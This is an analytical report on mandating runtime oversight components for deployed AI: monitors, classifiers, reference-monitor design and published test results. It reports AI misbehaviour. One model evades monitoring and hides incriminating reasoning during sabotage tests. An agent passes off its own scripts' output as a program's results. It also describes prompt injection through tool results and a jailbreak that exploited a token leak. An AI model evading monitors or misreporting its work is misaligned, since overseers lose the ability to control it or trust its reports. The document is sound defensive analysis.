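# Requiring runtime oversight of deployed AI models: what the component must do, what it misses, and whether to mandate it

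## What is a runtime oversight component, and what does it mean to require one?

A runtime oversight component is a part of a deployed AI system, separate from the model, that inspects the model's inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs and can intervene. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, and many products now connect such models to mailboxes, payment systems and computer terminals. The component may be a second model that screens each answer before the user receives it, or a small program that checks each command against a list of rules. It can intervene by blocking a message, holding it for a person to review, or ending the session. Many companies run such components voluntarily, and a mandate would make them a legal requirement.

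The developer trains the model, the host runs it on its computers, and the deployer offers it to people for a particular use. One company often fills all three roles, but when they are split, a requirement has to specify which company is responsible.

### One request, from the user to a tool and back

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI assistant to find the latest invoice from her supplier and pay it. The deployer's application adds standing instructions (the system prompt) to her message and sends the whole text to the host, which runs the model. The model can't open a mailbox itself, so it outputs a structured line of text that names a search tool and some search terms. A surrounding program, the harness, reads that line, runs the search and appends the result to the conversation. The host runs the model again, and this time the output is a call to the payment tool. The harness makes the payment,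 and a third run of the model produces the confirmation that the shopkeeper reads. Her one request took three runs of the model and two tool calls, and an oversight component could sit between any two of these steps.

| Position | What the component receives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | The user's message and the deployer's instructions | Whatever the model produces from them |
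| After the model, before the user | The finished answer | Actions the harness has already carried out |
| Between the model and its tools | Each tool call, and the text that comes back | Effects that the call does not declare |
| Under the harness, at the machine's own input and output | Every operation that leaves or enters the machine | The purpose of the operation |

The text that a tool returns also needs checking, because a stranger wrote the supplier's email and may have planted instructions in it. For this reason, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study of such planted instructions, defines a monitor as something that allows or denies every request from an agent (a model that acts through tools over several steps) and every read of untrusted text. In one example, the agent starts with a set of tools, gains others when trusted input arrives, and loses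 a fixed subset once it reads anything untrusted. Under such a rule, an agent that opened the supplier's email could lose the payment tool until the shopkeeper herself gave confirmation.

The table includes lower positions because monitors at the higher ones depend on the agent to label its actions accurately. *Kairos* (2026) points out that monitors at the tool layer receive only the actions an agent declares, so its design puts the monitor on the host machine, where every event in either direction has to pass. Kairos also holds each action in a staging area while the agent keeps working, and validates the action only when it is about to take effect. The monitor must then tell the agent about any refusal, or the agent will continue as if the refused action, such as a payment, had gone through.

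### How it differs from other safeguards

Training a model to refuse certain requests changes the model itself but adds nothing outside it, and a user who can train the model further may be able to undo the change. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe that outcome as the failure of a control, which they distinguish from having no control. A rule in the system prompt is not separate from the model either. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of coding agents, the model receives such a rule in the same input as the untrusted data it should govern, so the data can override the rule however carefully it is worded.

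Testing before release also differs from runtime oversight, because it ends before customers use the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for regulating the most capable models, lists risk assessment, outside scrutiny, deployment rules based on assessed risk, and monitoring after release as separate standards. Its example of a deployment safeguard is further training that makes the model more likely to avoid risky instructions. A developer could satisfy a law that required "safeguards" in that sense without installing a runtime oversight component.

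An audit examines a system or its records from outside, at intervals. It may rely on a runtime component's logs, but as Manheim and Homewood note, reading logs helps only if the auditor can work out from them what went wrong.

Human oversight of decisions is what many people think of first when they hear "oversight". A person who approves each output can in principle stop a bad one, but Manheim and Homewood argue that someone whose job is to approve what a computer has already determined only appears to supervise it, and that some systems run too fast for anyone to step in. In their example, a language model edits a complex program. Even the program's developers often do not understand what a change will do, so watching the edits in real time achieves little. A runtime component can call in a human for hard cases but does not need one for every message.

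Manheim and Homewood also distinguish control from oversight, which laws tend to conflate. They define control as operational measures, taken beforehand or in real time, that aim to prevent failures. Oversight either comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it works through detection, repair and incentives. By these definitions, a filter that blocks an answer is a control, while a log that an analyst opens next week is oversight. An automatic alert about unusual behaviour is also oversight, and it prevents harm only if somebody can then use a control to intervene. The term "runtime oversight component" is therefore a little loose, because the component must be able to intervene and much of what it does is control. A log alone could satisfy a statute that required only oversight in the strict sense.

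The boundary of the system is partly a choice. Some models write out intermediate reasoning and remove unacceptable material before they answer, and Manheim and Homewood treat the model and its reasoning as one system. On that view, the reasoning step is a control but not a component in the sense used here, because it is not separate from the model.

### The reference monitor

The idea of a checkpoint that no program can bypass is more than fifty years old. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusion that no commercial system could safely allow this. The panel was concerned about malicious users who had legitimate accounts and could write programs, because the usual defences only kept outsiders out.

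Its proposal was the reference monitor. Draw a table with every subject (a user or a program) down the side and every object (a file, a device, another program) along the top, and write in each cell what that subject may do to that object. The monitor checks every attempted access against the table. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a mechanism that someone can alter guarantees nothing.
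- It must always be invoked. If the operators suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and verifiable.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Anderson's second volume treats this as the same thing as being capable of proof.

Meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet, as Anderson showed with a Honeywell machine of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor is between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions long, far too many to verify.

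The rule about exemptions applies to AI almost unchanged. If a company exempts its own research tools from a filter, an inspector has to trust those tools as much as the filter. The panel also held that security added to a finished system seldom works, and that when friendly attackers find no flaw, the system's security is still unknown. These strict standards were set for military secrets and hostile insiders, so a filter added to a finished chat product may fall well short of them and still stop a good deal of casual misuse.

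Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), gave the second of Anderson's requirements the name it still has, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied this to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. For an AI service, complete mediation means that every request and every response passes through the component. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) shows one way to come close to this for agents that manage cloud infrastructure. The agent has no standing privileges, and every route for changing the infrastructure rejects all credentials except the broker's, so the agent cannot make changes without going through the broker.

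Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to deny access by default and grant it only with explicit permission. If such a mechanism is faulty, it refuses something it should allow, and somebody soon complains. A filter that looks for harmful content and passes everything else has the opposite default, so its worst errors are letting through content it should stop, which may go unnoticed. One partial remedy is to make the component fail closed, which means that service stops when the component breaks, instead of traffic going through unchecked.

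### Why a classifier cannot meet the whole standard

A component that judges the content of a conversation is normally a classifier, a model trained to sort text or actions into categories such as allowed and disallowed. Its quality is measured by two rates. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. Engineers can only estimate these rates from samples, not prove them, which makes Anderson's demand for a verifiable mechanism hard to meet.

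It is hard to prove that a classifier will flag every dangerous question about chemistry, partly because it has too many parameters for anyone to check by reading them. The bigger problem is that a proof needs an exact statement of what the mechanism should do, and there is no exact definition of a dangerous chemistry question. Kairos has the same problem with actions. Whether an action is authorised often depends on where a piece of information came from, which the monitor can only approximate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can write down in advance. A monitor that can answer only yes or no must then err towards refusing legitimate work or towards letting attacks through.

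A language model used as a monitor also has a vulnerability that Anderson's mechanism did not. *Ring-0 by Default* observes that such a monitor still receives text that the agent controls. Moving the check outside the monitored model is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

Formal methods can help with part of the job. *Tether* (2026) contrasts the language-model judges that many production agents now use with reference monitors in Anderson's sense, and presents a reference monitor for agents that type commands into a terminal. Its policy engine is written in Lean 4, a language in which programmers can prove theorems about programs, and the verified policy compiles directly into the running monitor. Such a proof can establish that the monitor enforces the written policy, but not that the policy forbids the right things. *AgentKernel* (2026) extends the reference monitor to claims, memories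 and plans in natural language, but it anchors enforcement at the boundary with the operating system and does not require anyone to trust the agent or its language model.

We can think of a component as a gate and a judge. The gate passes every message to the judge and enforces its verdict, and it can be small, ordinary code that engineers verify. The judge decides whether the content is acceptable. If the judge is a classifier, engineers can only measure its performance. A law that copied Anderson's three requirements word for word would therefore require the judge to be verifiable, which learned classifiers currently are not.

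### Three ways to write the duty

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort regulations by the stage of a firm's activity at which the state steps in. Applied to AI services, their types would look like this:

- **A duty to achieve a result** (performance-based): the provider must keep the share of dangerous requests that receive a usable answer below a stated figure.
- **A duty to follow a process** (management-based): the provider must identify how people could misuse the service, write a plan to prevent it, and keep records of how the plan works.
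- **A duty to install a named technology** (technology-based): the provider must run a separate classifier on every input and every output.

"Require a runtime oversight component" is, on its face, a duty to install one. The other two kinds of duty can also lead a firm to install one, as food safety rules show. Under rules the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996, meat and poultry processors must find the hazards at each stage of production, choose the points at which they can control them, set a limit for each point and plan what to do when a reading exceeds it. The firm picks the limits and the equipment, and inspectors may review the plan and the records. Under a similar rule, an AI company might well choose a classifier as one of its control points, even if no statute mentioned classifiers.

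The distinction between requiring a result and requiring a technology is also less sharp than the list suggests. For example, a rule that drivers must be able to see in the dark differs little from a rule that cars must have lights, a comparison the Mercatus Center takes from a 1988 American court case. Similarly, a rule that no dangerous answer may reach a user comes close to requiring a filter, although a developer might also try to comply by retraining the model.

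Coglianese and Lazer do not treat rules that require a firm to publish information as a fourth type. If the aim is to make managers pay attention to the harms their firm causes, disclosure is a basic process requirement. If the aim is only to inform the public, disclosure is the goal, and the regulator still has to choose how to achieve it.

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) have since applied the typology to AI, and they favor process. They consider fixed barriers unrealistic because AI is so varied, according to *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), a Society for Risk Analysis press release about the paper. That variety is a reason not to prescribe a single device for every AI product, but it is a weaker reason not to prescribe one for a few large language-model services, which resemble one another much more than AI products in general do.

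### Does it work, and does everything pass through it?

However a legislature writes the duty, its effect depends on how well the component performs on the traffic it receives and on coverage, the share of a model's use that passes through the component. Coverage of 100 per cent is called complete mediation.

Coverage falls short because people and software can usually use a model through several access paths, such as a chat product, a programming interface, a cloud reseller or a downloaded copy. A filter on the chat product does not cover the other paths. Developers also use their own models inside the company for research, training and testing (internal deployment), and give vetted outsiders versions with some safeguards relaxed (trusted access). Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's component. Even on a path where a company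 has promised a component, a regulator needs some evidence that it is running. One candidate is attestation, which is cryptographic evidence, usually from a chip, that a particular piece of software is running.

If *c* is the share of harmful use that passes through the component and *r* is its recall, the component flags *c* × *r* of all harmful use. If recall is 95 per cent and 60 per cent of harmful use passes through, the component flags 57 per cent. Raising recall to 99 per cent increases that figure to only 59 per cent, whereas raising *c* to 90 per cent at the original recall increases it to about 86 per cent. One cannot infer *c* from the share of ordinary traffic that passes through the component, because people whom the component blocks have a reason to move to a path without one. This movement, called displacement, can leave a component with excellent test results but very little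 harmful traffic to inspect.

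## What must the component do?

A runtime oversight component has six functions for the traffic that reaches it: it observes, judges, intervenes, records, reports and helps the operator recover. The first three are common practice among large developers. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, groups them as "detection and intervention". Its examples range from content filters to specially trained classifiers, with responses in proportion to the concern. The other three functions matter because the first three sometimes fail, and a company that keeps no records may never find out.

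| Function | Minimal version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Each user message and each final answer, one at a time | Whole conversations, tool calls and their results, written reasoning, and patterns across accounts |
| Judge | One classifier with a fixed threshold | A quick check on everything, a slower model for doubtful cases, and experts for the hardest |
| Intervene | Refuse the request | A range of responses, from holding one action to halting the agent or closing the account |
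| Record | Time, account and verdict for each flagged case | Enough to reconstruct the session, including the version and settings of the component |
| Report | Tell the user that the service refused | Also alert the customer and staff who can stop the work, and notify authorities of serious cases |
| Recover | Restart the service | Undo the agent's actions where possible, repair the flaw, and search old records for similar cases |

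A company could truthfully say it had the component even if it built only the features in the middle column. If a mandate requires the component but doesn't specify its functions, companies can choose how much of the right-hand column to build.

### What the component observes

The simplest component reads one message at a time. It can catch an explicit request, but sometimes a user's intent becomes clear only over a whole conversation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is OpenAI's published account of the tests and safeguards for its most capable broadly released model. It describes tests using conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI also has a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations.

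Some misuse takes much longer than a conversation. In its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a product that browses websites and runs code for its user, OpenAI reasoned that anyone using the model to build a biological weapon would have to probe it persistently for weeks or months. A single missed answer is therefore less serious, but the component has to connect requests from different days. For cyberattacks, OpenAI now considers users who spread individually permissible steps over several sessions, accounts and products. A component can consider these steps together only if it can link them to one person, which is hard when the person reaches the model through another company's app. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user to their traffic. If a company leaves it out, OpenAI presumably cannot tell that company's users apart.

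A component can also read the intermediate reasoning that many models write out. FAR.AI, a research group that spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent, considered this more robust than reading only the final output because the reasoning can reveal what the model is trying to do. It also warned that ChatGPT agent's safeguards relied so heavily on monitoring reasoning and tool use that this monitoring could become a single point of failure.

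Results for Astra make that warning more pressing. OpenAI found that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring during certain sabotage tasks when testers instructed it to. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions overall, so there may be less misbehaviour to detect. Still, a component that relied mainly on written reasoning could become less effective with each new model.

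### Why agents need checks before they act

A chatbot's answer has no effect until someone reads it, so the component can check it just before it is displayed. An agent's actions take effect while it is still working, so a component that reads only the shopkeeper's confirmation will detect a wrong payment after the money has gone.

A component that checks only the agent's final answer may miss a problem, because the answer can misdescribe what happened. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested ChatGPT agent, asked it to generate protein sequences with a specialised program. According to OpenAI, the agent could not install or run the program, so it wrote its own scripts and presented their output as the program's results. The answer would have looked like a success to a component that couldn't also see the agent's commands, which would have revealed the substitution.

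A check on the final answer can also come too late to keep information from the user. ChatGPT agent shows summaries of its progress as it works, and OpenAI acknowledged that forbidden biological content could briefly appear in them even if the component later blocked the answer. OpenAI considered the risk limited because it doubted that the summaries would be detailed enough to act on.

The component therefore has to check tool calls before the harness carries them out, or at least the calls with serious consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) cites a Singapore government framework that names four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that the user has set. An automated check could use the same list to decide which calls to examine.

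Checking each call on its own has the same weakness as reading one message at a time. In a submission to a US government consultation, which Casper and Mindermann quote, OpenAI argued that incidents may come "from the specific order and combination of tool calls". For example, an agent may have good reason to open a customer list or to email a stranger, but somebody should check if it does one straight after the other. The component can detect this only if it keeps the history of the session.

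Some actions also go wrong after they have started. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate oversight layer for agents that control robots. The layer first checks whether the agent may use a given skill, then whether the proposed action complies with the policy for that environment. While the robot moves, the layer monitors the sensor data and can interrupt the action, roll it back or hand control to a person.

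In 1,000 randomised trials, the layer intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, the rate at which the robot carried on unsafely fell from 100 per cent to 22.2 per cent. Rival designs that checked actions only beforehand did just as well at that stage, but they detected none of the violations that arose during execution, while the proposed layer detected 61.3 per cent. These simulated results are decent evidence that checks before and during an action catch different problems, but the percentages may not carry over to real robots or to software agents.

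An agent that remembers things between sessions may, months later, no longer behave like the one that testers approved. The companion report's principle of runtime assurance requires that an agent's accumulated state and actions continue to have the properties that testers validated. Under this principle, even saving a note to memory is an action worth checking, since its effects may appear weeks later. Casper and Mindermann advise developers to validate new information before the agent writes it to long-term memory, and to save checkpoints of that memory. They advise cloud platforms to isolate each session and clear it at the end.

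### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

Careful judgement takes time and computing power, and most messages don't need it. OpenAI dealt with this in ChatGPT agent by putting a cheap check in front of an expensive one. It had decided, as a precaution, to treat the product as having "High" biological capability under its internal risk policy, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The monitor works as follows:

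1. A fast classifier determines whether the content has to do with biology. If it doesn't, the check ends there.
2. If it does, a second model, which reasons before it answers, assigns the response to a category in a list of biological threats. "Weaponization" covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. "High-risk dual use" covers help that would make a real difference to someone modifying or spreading a self-replicating agent, including for vaccine research. "Low-risk dual use" covers general scientific explanation.
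3. The category determines whether the user may see the response.

The monitor runs on all of the product's traffic, scanning the user's messages, calls to external tools and the final output in each turn. A request for tax advice should go no further than the first classifier. A question about how vaccines work should reach the second model, which should rate it low risk. A virologist who needs detailed help with a failed experiment may have the answer blocked, and OpenAI was preparing a trusted access programme for such users.

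OpenAI set the first classifier's threshold to catch at least 95 per cent of biology-related content. On a sample resembling real traffic, its recall was 96.0 per cent and its precision, the share of flagged cases that belong in the category, was 73.7 per cent. A false alarm at this stage does little harm, because the second model can clear it. The second model had a recall of 83.8 per cent and a precision of 64.7 per cent on a deliberately difficult set, which included attacks that had got past an earlier version and borderline cases labelled by biology experts. It probably performs better on ordinary traffic, but a skilled attacker with a new method might evade it more often than these figures suggest.

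The two recall figures can't be multiplied to give a recall of about 80 per cent for the whole monitor, because the first concerns biology of every kind and the second concerns dangerous content among hard cases. The second model never receives anything the first one misses, so the monitor's recall can't exceed the first classifier's recall *on dangerous content*. That could be above 96 per cent if dangerous requests tend to be obviously biological, or below it if people disguise them.

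The monitor is also only one layer of protection. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and without the monitor it responded safely to 87.9 per cent of a set of challenging prompts from biology experts. FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities in the product, each of which could be used to bypass some layers but not all.

OpenAI later gave gpt-5-thinking the same "High" classification. It still uses the two-stage design, and for Astra it applies the design to cybersecurity as well as to biology and chemistry. The first stage now combines several classifiers, and a flag from any of them sends the case to the second stage. Some are activation classifiers, which look for patterns in the numbers inside the model as it produces an answer. The second stage is a specially trained reasoning model that categorizes each response and blocks those it rates high risk. In OpenAI's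 offline tests, it performed comparably to the monitor for GPT-5.5, an earlier model.

OpenAI trains and tunes activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. The classifiers take the model's internal numbers as input, so a deployer with only API access couldn't build one itself.

### Delay and certainty

The component can hold all output until it has checked it, which blocks any harmful content it recognises but makes every user wait. Alternatively, it can let an answer appear word by word and interrupt only when it suspects harm, which is how OpenAI uses activation classifiers in higher-risk settings. If the model's activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check reviews it, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. Most users notice nothing, and a false alarm causes a short delay.

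The third option is to check the model's work as it happens, without delaying it. OpenAI does this with a newer monitor that looks for signs that Astra is acting outside its user's instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission. The monitor examines the agent's reasoning, its actions and the conversation, and can pause or end the conversation when it detects a serious problem. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

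How much delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm an action could do and whether it can be reversed. Suppose a thorough check takes two seconds and an agent makes 200 tool calls. Checking every call adds almost seven minutes, while checking only the five that send money or delete files adds ten seconds. Parallel monitoring may be enough for the other 195, but it is a poor choice for those five because a verdict that arrives after an irreversible action can only help prevent future ones. The staging area proposed in *Kairos* is a possible compromise because the agent keeps working while its action waits for approval.

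### Choosing a response

Refusing is the mildest intervention, and a mistaken refusal deprives the user of one answer. But the user can rephrase and try again, so refusal alone does little to stop someone who can keep trying for weeks. Stopping an answer midway is similar, except that the user keeps whatever has already appeared. If the classifier is slow, that may be all but the last step of a dangerous recipe.

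Switching the user to a weaker model keeps the service running. This makes sense when the danger lies in the stronger model's extra ability, and it will annoy an innocent user less than a refusal. It achieves nothing if the weaker model can also answer the dangerous question, so both models need oversight. The closest measure OpenAI may take is to restrict a suspicious account's access to the most advanced biological or cyber capabilities. It can also keep the account on Astra and make the model refuse a wider range of requests.

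Suspending an account stops the whole series of attempts, which suits the slow misuse that OpenAI expects in biology. OpenAI tried this by running two days of its expert testers' traffic through its enforcement process for ChatGPT agent. It reported that all the active testers were queued for human review and that staff banned their accounts. The testers were trying hard to extract dangerous material, so a more patient user might be harder to spot. A mistaken suspension also deprives someone of every legitimate use, and a banned person may open another account. OpenAI calls enforcement by account "a coarse tool" in fields where the same knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders.

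When the component asks a human, it can ask a company reviewer, who can judge whether the user is dangerous, or the user himself, who can judge only whether the agent is doing what he wanted. If the user is the attacker, he will approve. Casper and Mindermann describe how Operator, an earlier browsing agent from OpenAI, asked the user for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required him to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

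The difficulty with asking users to confirm actions is approval fatigue. Perplexity and Anthropic, which both make agents, have warned that users who see many prompts begin to approve them without reading. Microsoft's answer is to send people only the uncertain or high-impact actions. Anthropic's data on real use are somewhat more encouraging, because experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. People seem to oversee agents best when the component refers only a few decisions to them.

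As a last resort, the component must be able to halt the agent. The companion report's principle of interruptibility requires that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the controls for doing so. The surrounding system must therefore control the stop mechanism, outside the agent's reasoning, because a stop command sent as a message to the model works only if the model cooperates.

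Casper and Mindermann also want intermediate steps between letting an agent run and shutting it down. IBM has proposed a "containment ladder" in which the system first slows the agent's tool calls, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and permanently shuts it down only in critical cases. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can redirect it partway through a task without abandoning the task. Such steps make false alarms less disruptive, so operators will be more willing to act on a weak suspicion.

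### Records and reports

The information a component can record also limits what it can do. Some programs send requests to Astra without a lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI still monitors these requests and can send alerts about them, but it can't connect them into one sequence or automatically pause the conversation. OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor for unauthorised actions at all on an older interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. A rule that only required "monitoring" would not distinguish between these cases.

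A useful record lets an investigator reconstruct what happened without relying on the agent's own summary. Casper and Mindermann discuss a proposal to record a summary of the agent's plan together with each tool's inputs and outputs and whether each step complied with policy. The record should also include the component's version and settings. Without them, an investigator can't tell whether a dangerous answer got through because the classifier misclassified it or because someone had raised the threshold.

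Detailed records conflict with privacy, however. OpenAI promises some customers that it will not retain their data, so it can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. A legal duty to keep full records would have to override such promises or make an exception for them.

Reports should go to whoever can do something about the problem. The shopkeeper and the agent both need to be told plainly that the payment did not go through. OpenAI's business customers can have alerts about Astra sent automatically to their own security teams, and inside OpenAI the equivalent system pages staff who can stop the work. In extreme cases OpenAI may also notify the police.

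### Recovery and updates

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done, and it may leave a task half finished. Casper and Mindermann give the job of reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment it runs in, whether the deployer, the platform or both. They cite Google Cloud's suggestion to group an agent's actions into bundles that an operator can reverse as a unit. This works for files and database entries but not for an email that someone has read, and reversing a bank transfer may need the recipient's cooperation. In the simulations by Qin and colleagues, recovery succeeded in 90.7 per cent of cases, but a dropped object may stay broken. Checking an action beforehand therefore matters more when an operator is less able to reverse it.

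Recovery also covers the agent's memory. If an agent has stored a malicious instruction from a web page, restarting the agent will reload the instruction, which is one reason for the checkpoints mentioned above.

The component also needs repair when attacks get past it. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI set up a team that collects reports of vulnerabilities from social media, its own traffic and outside researchers, whom it pays. The team confirms that an attack works and that the safeguards missed it, then patches the automated systems and, if necessary, changes the policy or retrains the model. Before release, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found seven universal attacks, which work across many forbidden requests. OpenAI patched all seven. By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI was using more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for such attacks, and it planned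 to continue after release.

These numbers suggest that a component will always need updates. If a regulator had to approve every change, known holes would stay open during each review. Updating without approval is also risky, because a patch can reopen an old hole. For Astra, OpenAI therefore repeated known attacks and found no material loss of protection. New searches found further attacks, which OpenAI then addressed. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both singly and together, because parts that work well alone can fail in combination.

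### When the component breaks

OpenAI reported "system reliability" above 99.9 per cent for both stages of the ChatGPT agent monitor. If this means the share of checks that run to completion, a service that runs ten million checks a day could have up to 10,000 that fail to finish. Unless the component fails closed, meaning that it withholds any answer it couldn't check, those answers go out unchecked and attackers have a reason to try to break it.

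A system can fail closed without shutting down entirely. In a two-stage design, if the second model is unavailable, the operator can release what the first classifier has cleared and hold the rest. If the first classifier breaks, the operator can send all traffic to the second model and accept the delay, or stop. An agent could keep reading documents while the component holds its payments. The operator also has to plan for tasks already in progress, because stopping abruptly halfway through a transfer may do more damage than the action the component was supposed to check.

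Monitoring that runs in parallel needs a mechanism to stop the agent if the monitor fails. Because the agent doesn't wait for a verdict, it will otherwise keep working when the monitor silently goes down. One solution is to give the agent permissions that expire after a few seconds unless the monitor renews them.

### Independence and control of the settings

A monitor should not depend on the agent's account of itself. The companion report requires monitoring for drift to run independently of the agent, but leaves open whether the developer, the platform or someone else operates it. Independence also matters in training. If the model's own refusals and the monitor each miss 10 per cent of dangerous requests, 1 per cent get past both when their errors are unrelated, but 10 per cent do when they miss the same requests. For this reason, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from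 its classifiers. That should reduce the overlap, but both still follow one company's view of what is dangerous.

Independence from the people who sell the product is harder to achieve. Because customers complain about false alarms and not about missed cases, a team responsible for sales or usage will tend to favour looser settings. A company can counter this by giving a separate team control of the thresholds, so that product managers can request changes but not make them. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews safeguards before a launch and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership, which is also responsible for the product, makes the decision.

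Settings deserve as much protection as code, because changing a single number can disable a component that still appears to be running. These settings include thresholds, definitions of forbidden content, and the lists of exempt accounts and of tools that need a check. To keep them out of the agent's reach, Singapore's authorities recommend running critical safeguards, such as stop switches, on a separate control plane, the part of the infrastructure from which operators manage the system (guidance cited by Casper and Mindermann). Huawei forbids agents on its operating system to disable the "back" key or the functions that end a program.

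According to the companion report, its controls address agents that malfunction or that someone has compromised or misused, but not the broader risk from an agent that works exactly as its engineers built it and pursues the wrong goals effectively.

A company can protect the settings from staff by requiring a second person to approve every change and keeping a log of who changed what. However, Casper and Mindermann expect deployers to set thresholds that suit their own circumstances, and a bank and a games company will reasonably choose differently. The developer could allow for this by fixing a minimum that deployers can tighten but not loosen.

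## How well do such components work, and what do they cost?

Setting a classifier's threshold to catch more harm also makes it refuse more innocent requests, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. A regulator would also want to know how much computing power and delay the component adds. Anthropic has published detailed figures for classifiers that guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those figures concern misuse by users. There is much less evidence on how well a component detects a model that acts outside its instructions.

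### Anthropic's first classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's answers. They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list for chemical weapons, for example, permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote sample requests and answers for each category. The team translated and paraphrased these, added known types of attack, and mixed in harmless material. If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new training data.

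The team wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. They reasoned that a single leaked answer is of very little help to a novice, who needs many detailed answers to build a weapon and can't tell which ones are wrong.

Anthropic ran two experiments on different versions of the classifiers, and their results are easy to confuse. In the first, it invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to extract answers to ten forbidden questions. The team estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six at a similar level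 of detail. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did, so this is evidence of how well classifiers resist attack when their owner accepts many wrongful refusals.

The classifiers in the second experiment needed less computation, so Anthropic could plausibly run them in a real product. The team tested them automatically on attacks kept out of the training data. The model refused 14 per cent of these attacks without the classifiers and over 95 per cent with them. The classifiers also raised refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. I put less weight on the 95 per cent figure than on the human test, because a paid attacker can study the defence and adapt.

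One participant in the human test appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful content, but the software around it let through up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) before stopping the answer. An inspector who tested only the classifier would have missed this flaw.

### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found a weakness in this design. Its two classifiers checked the question and the answer separately, and some attacks looked harmless to each. The team replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer as it is generated, together with the conversation that led to it. This made the system more robust but required about 50 per cent more compute, so they put a check that uses little compute in front of it, in a two-stage design like OpenAI's.

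In the final system, the lightweight check is a linear probe, a simple kind of activation classifier. It multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to score harmfulness. Because the model already computes those numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the team estimates that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

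Two changes to the training made the probe much better:

- The team averaged the score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word could not condemn a whole answer.
- They gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, and a dangerous answer may open with a harmless paragraph. Ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of every such opening.

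If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier built from a small Claude model reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In tests on about 7,000 attempted attacks, this combination outperformed the probe alone, the classifier alone, and a pair of separate language-model classifiers, probably because the probe and the classifier make less similar mistakes than two language-model classifiers do.

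The team paid people to attack four systems in turn. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computation, relative to the old design | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design (separate input and output classifiers) | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
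| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

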